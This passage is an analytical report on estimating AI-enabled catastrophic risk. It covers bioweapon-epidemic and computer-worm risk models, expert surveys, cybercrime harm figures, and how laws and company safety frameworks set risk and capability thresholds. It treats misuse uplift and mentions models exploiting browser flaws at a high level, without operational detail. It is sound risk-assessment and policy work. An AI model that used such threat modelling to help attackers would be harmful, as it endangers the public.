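A 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the baseline estimate is 2,000 because Righetti multiplies ranges rather than single values. His Monte Carlo simulation produces 100,000 estimates of expected deaths per year, and 2,000 is their median. The 0.15% is also a median, but the 2.5 million is an average over a range from 100,000 to 10 million, and the deadliest outbreaks raise that average.

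To illustrate the problem, suppose a warehouse owner thinks the annual chance of a burglary could be 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and that a burglary could cost $10,000, $100,000 or $700,000. The three chances are equally likely, as are the three costs, so there are nine equally likely estimates of the expected annual loss.

| | Costs $10,000 | Costs $100,000 | Costs $700,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% chance | $10 | $100 | $700 |
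| 1% chance | $100 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| 5% chance | $500 | $5,000 | $35,000 |

The median of the nine estimates is $700. Multiplying the median chance by the median cost gives the wrong answer, $1,000, because the product of two medians generally isn't the median of the products. Multiplying the median chance by the average cost ($270,000) gives $2,700, which is neither the median nor the average of the nine. This mixes a median with an average, as 0.15% × 2.5 million does. If the chance and cost are independent, multiplying their averages gives the average estimate. The average chance is 2.03%, and 2.03% × $270,000 is $5,490, the average of the nine estimates.

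The medians for separate groups don't necessarily add up to the median for all the groups combined. Righetti's median estimates for the annual chance of an attack are 0.35% from PhDs, 0.1% from science graduates and 0.05% from everyone else. These sum to 0.5%, but his median estimate for all three groups together is 1%.

An expected loss is an average, but the 2,000 and 14,000 that Righetti calls "expected deaths" are medians. The averages must be higher. In the AI scenario, one simulation in 20 gave at least 305,000 deaths a year, and those simulations alone add more than 15,000 to the average, which puts it above the median of 14,000. The 12,000 additional deaths in the report's abstract are the difference between the two medians, so that figure is not an expected loss either.

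There is still a case for publishing the median, because the average depends heavily on how far the ranges extend, which is mostly guesswork, while the median barely changes. It would be best to publish both and label them.

### Which factor matters most for epidemics

Righetti attributes the width of his baseline range mainly to the willingness of PhDs and to the deadliest epidemics. In most of his sources, the average death toll per epidemic, based on historical data, is between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cuts this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million, so much of the average comes from very rare events.

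AI's effect on expected deaths depends on how it changes both technical success and willingness to attack. Raising the technical success of science graduates to 10%, with everything else at baseline, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness to attack to one per million, about 33 times the baseline, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000. If a better chance of success also attracts more attackers, a trial that measures only technical success could therefore miss most of the increase.

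The number of successful attacks also depends on how long people persist. Righetti estimates that of the people who would work on an attack for a month, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. In the survey he used, about 85% of the successes forecast for science graduates came from people who kept going for at least six months. AI that only speeds up the most determined few would add little to the total. To raise it a lot, AI would have to enable people who give up after three to six months to succeed before they quit, which Righetti considers a fairly high bar.

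### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model in spring 2025. He advised them to spend about five hours on it. They entered their own ranges for each factor, saw the resulting estimate, and could then give a different one.

| | Baseline (90% range) | AI crosses both thresholds (90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers' median chance per year | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
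| Reviewers' median expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The two medians differ by 6,000 deaths a year, half of Righetti's 12,000. The agreement on the baseline is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates. He accepted this risk of anchoring so that they would have more information. The reviewers still disagreed a good deal with each other, and on several factors one reviewer's whole range lay outside another's. Their uncertainty also grew in the later steps of the model. The typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the deaths.

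For the six experts taken separately, the median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Probably no single expert gave this combination of answers. Each median is the middle answer to a separate question, and different people can be in the middle each time.

### Safeguards, and what later trials add

Righetti assumes in his AI scenarios that nobody adds safeguards, because he wanted to help developers decide whether safeguards are worth having. The 14,000 figure therefore applies only if AI crosses both thresholds and people can use it without new restrictions. He mentions filtering what a model will answer, removing dangerous material from training data and limiting who gets access, and thinks such measures could reduce the risk substantially while keeping most of the benefits.

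No published trial has shown AI crossing the technical threshold. The closest is the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant uplift on its main outcome. A rise of 10 percentage points, to about 17%, is just inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial also lasted eight weeks, while Righetti's threshold allows three months and requires a complete project. So the models of mid-2025 were probably below the threshold, but this is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

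### What past worms cost

Since 2009, two data-damaging computer worms, both from 2017, have each caused at least $1 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion.

Even these figures are rough. The NotPetya estimate relies mainly on one academic study, which added up $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies. The study found another $7.3 billion by comparing businesses further down their supply chains with similar unaffected ones. A cruder method that starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to Ukraine gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti scaled up their WannaCry estimate from the costs to English hospitals, and they think the total could have been as high as $4 billion.

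WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done far more damage. A researcher largely stopped WannaCry after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers were mainly targeting Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti tried four ways of estimating the worst case.

| Method | Worst-case damage |
| --- | --- |
| WannaCry keeps spreading at its early rate for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the world the same share of GDP as Ukraine | $408 billion |
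| The world replaces the same share of its computers as Ukraine lost | $25 billion |
| Three scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion |

In the WannaCry method, a difference of 11 hours changes the estimate by a factor of 650. Halstead and Righetti reject the top of that range because defenders would have reacted, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. Their replacement figure seems to contain an error, since 100 million computers at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion. They settle on roughly $100 billion, based mostly on the Lloyd's scenarios. Because security has improved since 2017, they treat $150 billion as about the most damage a worm could do today.

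The historical baseline is much lower. Two attacks in about 16 years is a rate of 13% a year, and $11 billion over the same period is about $0.7 billion a year, which Halstead and Righetti describe as on the order of $1 billion. The rate is imprecise because two events are compatible with anything from one attack every two years to one every 66 years.

### Attackers who can and attackers who would

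Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they multiply ability (the chance that its members could launch a major worm within a year) by willingness (the chance that at least one of them would do so if able). They then combine the five results, p₁ to p₅, by the same rule as for a gang that can try both the door and the roof:

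chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this chance by the damage gives the expected loss from the first major worm of the year. The model excludes later worms because a first attack might lead people to improve their defences or might inspire imitators.

| Attackers | Able today (authors) | Willing (authors) | Willing (experts) | Willing (superforecasters) |
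| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyists | About 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | About 0% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten | 0.1–5% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea or Iran | 5–60% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 90–100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

This kind of attack is fairly rare, despite the damage it can do, because the individuals willing to carry it out lack the ability and the most capable states are much less willing. The AI scenario removes part of this mismatch. Halstead and Righetti suppose that a study finds AI lets a quarter of individual professionals reach a stated technical capability within three months of full-time work. They consider the lack of this capability the main thing that stops such people today.

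In the model, this raises expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The ability of individual professionals is the factor AI changes most. It starts near zero, so it can rise a lot, while their willingness is already close to its maximum.

The largest disagreement is over teams of about ten, which include criminal gangs and some terrorist groups. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of these teams at 4%, because gangs mostly want money and avoid attracting the police, and no terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm. The superforecasters put it at 90%. The exact reason for the gap is unknown, because the respondents never saw Halstead and Righetti's estimates or discussed their own.

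The experts' figures for the most capable states look too high. Multiplying their medians for ability and willingness implies about a one-in-three chance each year of an attack from those states alone. Medians don't multiply exactly, but the record since 2009 contains only one such attack. Only four experts answered these questions, so one or two unusual answers could have shifted the result. Halstead and Righetti also regret leaving out a separate factor for the number of attackers, since a class with a million members is far more likely to include a willing attacker than a class with only a few.

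### Asking for the total directly

Halstead and Righetti also asked people to estimate the overall risk. Of the 33 people they invited, 13 superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. Seventeen of these 21 answered again in a second round in December 2025 and January 2026, including the four experts mentioned above. Participants received an average of about $700. The experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Everyone read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities, which avoided the anchoring problem in the epidemic review.

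The table shows the median first-round answers for 2026. The baseline chances are approximate because they come from the reported increases of 3.5 times and three times.

| | Experts: baseline | Experts: AI scenario | Superforecasters: baseline | Superforecasters: AI scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

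The baseline damage figures are more than ten times the historical average, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. Smaller worms can't explain the gap, because worms spread exponentially and the few largest should cause most of the harm.

The way the survey produced the totals may be part of the explanation. Respondents gave a probability for each band of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage in its band. The median respondent in both groups put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at about 0.1%. That band alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, although even the bottom of the band is more than six times the $150 billion that Halstead and Righetti consider feasible.

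The abstract on GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* page reports the two- to fivefold rise "to tens of billions of dollars". It includes a general warning of high uncertainty but omits the authors' doubts about this baseline. The multiple is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. If people overestimate the damage by the same factor with and without AI, the errors cancel in the ratio.

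### Open release and slow repairs

The AI scenario assumes that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. The formula for the increase also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. These assumptions raise the estimate.

Halstead and Righetti asked the first-round participants about two alternative policies. A developer could keep the model private and train it to refuse dangerous requests, or give selected defenders a four-month head start before releasing it openly. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but individual answers varied widely. Several participants expected refusals to stop mainly less skilled attackers, and worried that a capable group could steal the model. Others doubted that four months would be long enough, or thought the eventual open release would undo much of the benefit.

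The effect may also be temporary. Halstead and Righetti expect the risk to rise for two weeks to three months after a release. AI can help developers write fixes quickly, but users still take time to install them. After perhaps six to 12 months, defenders would start to benefit from new software that developers had checked with AI before selling it. An estimate of an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year might therefore fit the first year much better than the fifth.

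### What Claude Mythos changed

The survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos. The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. (The report's summary and main text differ by a year.) Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts "appear conservative".

They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit a set of known browser flaws and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Given the same flaws, Mythos succeeded 181 times. They find it hard to rule out that a Mythos-level model would meet their threshold if it were released openly without safeguards. Nobody had done that when they wrote, so they judged that AI hadn't reached the threshold. The strongest results had also come from expert teams with large computing budgets, while the threshold concerns moderately skilled individuals.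 But in the same part of the report they also state flatly that models can't yet do what the threshold requires, and a reader who stops there would miss their doubt about an open release.

Halstead and Righetti hadn't studied the models of mid-2026 in depth. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page dates the report to July 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The estimate also leaves out worms that adapt as they spread. University of Toronto researchers demonstrated one on a simulated company network in June, according to Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026).

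### How far each worst case shrinks

| | Epidemics | Worms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large loss | 2.5 million deaths | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year, baseline | 2,000 deaths | $0.7 billion to $1 billion |
| Large loss divided by expected loss | 1,250 | 100 to 150 |
| Increase per year if AI crosses the thresholds, without safeguards | 12,000 deaths | $1 billion to $10 billion |

The 2.5 million figure is the average for an outbreak that takes off, so it isn't strictly a worst case. The baseline is one five-thousandth of 10 million deaths, the top of Righetti's range.

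The expected loss is lower than the worst case for different reasons in the two estimates. For epidemics, almost all of the reduction comes from rarity, because a 0.15% annual chance means about one epidemic in 670 years. Major worms are much more common, at about one every eight years. Most of their reduction comes from size, since the two that happened cost an average of $5.5 billion, about an eighteenth of the worst case.

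The expected loss is still large because the probabilities, though small, aren't small enough to offset losses of this size. An outbreak that kills 2.5 million people would cause less than one expected death a year only if its annual probability were below one in 2.5 million. Righetti's baseline probability is almost 4,000 times higher than that. If AI crossed his thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the chance of an epidemic over ten years would be about 10%.

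Righetti also converts the 12,000 additional deaths into money, using a US government value of about $8.75 million per life, and gets roughly $100 billion a year. That is between ten and 100 times the increase that Halstead and Righetti calculate for worms. But the two estimates use different thresholds, AI may reach one of them years before the other, and the epidemic estimate has no record of past attacks to check it against, so it doesn't follow that AI developers should worry about epidemics ten times as much.

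## Reporting the estimate and using it in a decision

A careful reader can tell from the details GovAI published that its estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year is the difference between two medians. But most people who see a risk estimate read only the summary, so the summary has to include whatever they need to interpret the number.

### Rewriting a warehouse claim

Suppose a newspaper reports that a new lock opener "puts $10 million of stock at risk". An adviser to the warehouse's owner, using the estimates for three gangs from the section on building an estimate, could write this instead:

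> The lock opener raises the expected loss from burglary next year from $10,000 to about $21,000, with a plausible range of $11,000 to $34,000. The chance of at least one burglary is about 2%, up from 1%. The chance of losing more than $3 million is about 0.1%. The worst case, in which a gang empties the building, is a loss of $10 million. These figures assume that the owner keeps the current locks and alarm. They depend most on whether the tool attracts a third gang. If it doesn't, the expected loss is about $14,000.

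| Part of the report | Mistake a reader could make without it |
| --- | --- |
| Worst case, labelled as such | Taking $10 million for a forecast |
| Expected loss, with a range | Having nothing to compare with the cost of a precaution |
| One or two exceedance probabilities | Expecting to lose about $21,000 every year |
| Baseline | Blaming the tool for the whole $21,000 |
| Period | Reading an annual figure as a ten-year total |
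| Assumed safeguards | Using the same figure after the locks have changed |
| Factor that would change the conclusion | Not knowing what to check first |

The range of $11,000 to $34,000 describes how unsure the adviser is about the average annual loss, and the loss in any one year is unlikely to fall inside it. The warehouse loses nothing in about 98 years out of 100, and a burglary costs $1 million on average. The exceedance probabilities show how rare and how large the losses are. The 0.1% chance of losing more than $3 million in a year assumes that one burglary in 20 takes more than that, and the adviser chose $3 million because a larger loss would close the business.

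Suppose the owner can rent a stronger lock for $6,000 a year, which would cancel the tool's advantage and keep the third gang away. The lock prevents an average loss of $11,000 a year if the third gang would otherwise have come and $4,000 if not, so it is worth renting if the chance of a third gang is above about 29%. If the gang would come, the lock saves more than its rent across the experts' whole range of estimates for the door, so asking the police about new gangs is probably more useful than testing more locks. An owner who couldn't survive a $3 million loss might rent the lock even if a third gang were less likely than 29%, because the lock also halves the chance of such a loss.

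### A survey that reports severity and likelihood together

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts divided their probability among levels of severity, so the results cover both worst-case exposure and expected loss. The "catastrophic" level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as global democratic collapse. The experts also gave estimates under two sets of safeguards.

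| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Reporting only the average severity would have hidden most of the differences between the risks. Competition between developers ties with two other risks for the highest average severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower than theirs. False information scores almost as high on severity (3.44), but its chance of catastrophe is only 12.8%. The average severity also isn't an expected loss, because the levels cover such unequal amounts of harm. "Substantial" physical harm stops at 99 casualties and "severe" goes up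 to a million deaths, but each counts as one step on the scale.

The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks includes financial losses above $100 billion, so it isn't the probability that AI-enabled weapons will kill a million people. Cybercrime already costs roughly $500 billion a year, according to the estimate that Anterola and colleagues use. An expert could therefore reach $100 billion by adding up five years of ordinary cyberattacks, without imagining any disaster.

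The results also don't mean that some catastrophe is nearly certain. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But the researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two rows.

The percentages are probably too high. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and each participant rated only risks in their own field. The researchers also cite evidence that specialists give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. The published interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, and doesn't account for these possible biases.

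The researchers described the second set of safeguards only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", to avoid anchoring the experts on a budget, so they may have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% is therefore evidence that the experts think safeguards would help, but it can't show which ones.

### Likelihood in current laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specify how severe a catastrophic harm must be but are much vaguer about how likely it must be, and neither definition includes a probability. As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, both laws define catastrophic risks as those that contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. California's definition applies to a single incident.

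OpenAI wrote a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with the California law. It covers "foreseeable and material risks" of severe harm. That wording excludes far-fetched harms, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance is material.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own safety framework. The law doesn't set a level of risk that every framework has to meet, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it could be fined for breaking.

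Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary for the Code. In it, OpenAI says it estimates probability and severity for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but doesn't give a number for those levels.

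### Likelihood in company policies

| Company and version | Example of a threshold | How likelihood enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2026 | AI gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | OpenAI considers probability when it judges the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | AI helps enough with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Expected harm" includes it |
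| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Developers should argue that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe |

None of these thresholds includes a probability. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to marginal risk as this report defines it, and its cyber threshold specifies a baseline, a world without generative AI. But an outsider can't check whether a model has crossed the threshold without knowing how much harm counts as "severe". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated to version 3.1 in April 2026, still consists primarily of capability thresholds. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

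Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the phrase "significantly more likely" in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, because if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It does expect to meet the recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons. It commits more firmly to maintaining its existing protections and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

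Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for much larger harms than the laws do, such as threats to humanity's survival. An incident that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but probably not Anthropic's. The company addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

Anthropic (2026) wrote in February, when it introduced Risk Reports, that they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The headings of its August *Risk Report* (2026) mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers, such as "very unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and expected harm that "is low". These words are useful in a decision only if the reader knows what range of probabilities each one covers.

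The name of a threshold can also lead readers to overestimate risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses "High" for a capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. A High rating is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a model poses a high risk.

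### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them before anyone gets hurt. The test doesn't require a forecast of how many criminals will use the model, and outsiders with access can repeat it. In April 2026, after tests that included the 32-step cyber exercise described earlier, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber capability, added safeguards, set up a programme for trusted users and published the results. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same exercise, but the result didn't trigger anything under Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber threshold. The company was still free to take precautions.

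Some thresholds involve forecasting. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met if the company expects the speed of AI progress to double, even if it hasn't observed this yet.

The main argument against capability thresholds is that you can't tell from them how much risk the developer accepts. Two companies could use the same threshold and accept very different risks if one lets anyone download its model and the other checks every customer. The risk can also rise while the capability stays the same, for instance if more criminals start using AI.

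Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the probability of a given amount of damage. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that threshold, and test for them. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because risk estimates were still too unreliable to use directly.

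Suppose the warehouse owner decides that no new burglary tool should add more than $5,000 a year to the expected loss. With two gangs, the added loss reaches that limit when a tool gives them a 75% chance of getting through the door, which a locksmith can test before the tool goes on sale. If the tool also attracts a third gang, the added loss reaches the limit at 50%, the chance the gangs had without the tool. The owner would then have to lower the capability threshold from 75% to 50%, even though the tool performs the same. Anyone who publishes a capability threshold should therefore also state the number of attackers, the safeguards and the acceptable loss they assumed.

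### How twelve companies scored

Few companies had taken the first of these steps by 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria. One criterion was whether the company had defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. All 12 scored below 25% on this.

| Result | Score |
| --- | --- |
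| Anthropic, the highest overall | 34% |
| Median overall | 18% |
| Cohere, the lowest overall | 8% |
| A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion | 54% |

The reviewers worked at SaferAI and based their criteria on a framework that SaferAI researchers helped write, so low scores partly reflect a failure to follow SaferAI's own advice. The scores also measure written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises. The scores predate the current policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but OpenAI's 2026 framework would still not fully meet the criterion, because it mentions acceptable risk without defining it.

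Stelling and colleagues make a good case for an explicit tolerance. Without one, a company sets its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders have nothing to compare those safeguards with. It is also obvious when a company weakens a written limit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They adapted their criteria from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of accidents to learn from.

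### An attempt at a common cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to connect expected harm to a threshold that every company could share. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who compared 27 earlier estimates and combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. It includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which is best treated as a minimum because many never report.

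Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of crime and estimated what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing that takes over people's accounts, they assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI and a loss of $10,000 per success. They assumed that AI adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

0.2 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

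The ten results add up to the $67.9 billion a year mentioned earlier, which assumes the public can use the model freely through the developer's service. The total depends on the baseline and on who has access.

| Who can use the model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
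| The public, through the developer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Anterola and colleagues warn that their parameters are illustrative. They chose the inputs for the ten kinds of crime so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. The differences between the rows of their table come from multipliers they chose without citing evidence. For example, they assumed that a downloadable model does twice as much harm as one with public access. The table therefore can't show that vetting users works. It is more useful for giving auditors a target. To bring the total below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of its level with public access.

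They took that $1 billion from SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident. Their total is an annual average made up mostly of small crimes, so the comparison is awkward. They acknowledge this and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. A total of $67.9 billion doesn't mean that any single attack would be catastrophic under the law.

Anterola and colleagues propose that extra safeguards should start when a model can complete the whole 32-step exercise at least some of the time with a fixed computing budget. This is easy to test, but their harm estimate gives little reason to set the threshold there. They calculate that a model that never completes the exercise still adds about $49.9 billion a year in harm, compared with $55.9 billion for one at the level of GPT-5.5. Both figures are far above the $1 billion reference. Anterola and colleagues state that the threshold doesn't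 depend on the dollar figures, and justify it on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the exercise. Completing it may be a sensible warning sign, but it isn't a capability threshold derived from an acceptable level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues had in mind.

### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold for biological attacks, because sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can check experts' guesses against records. GovAI accepted such guesses and published a number with wide ranges. An estimate like this is reasonable for deciding whether safeguards are worth having, but it would be hard to hold a company to a limit that nobody can measure.

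Under one possible future threshold, experts would estimate how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Extra safeguards would start if at least a tenth of the simulation runs showed an improvement above a set level, such as a doubling. The improvement would also have to come from the stages that currently stop most attackers, because help with the easy stages changes little.

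Anterola and colleagues set this threshold for mass-casualty attacks because the companies' own policies concern such attacks. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths, so a model could pose a catastrophic risk under that definition while staying below the proposed threshold.
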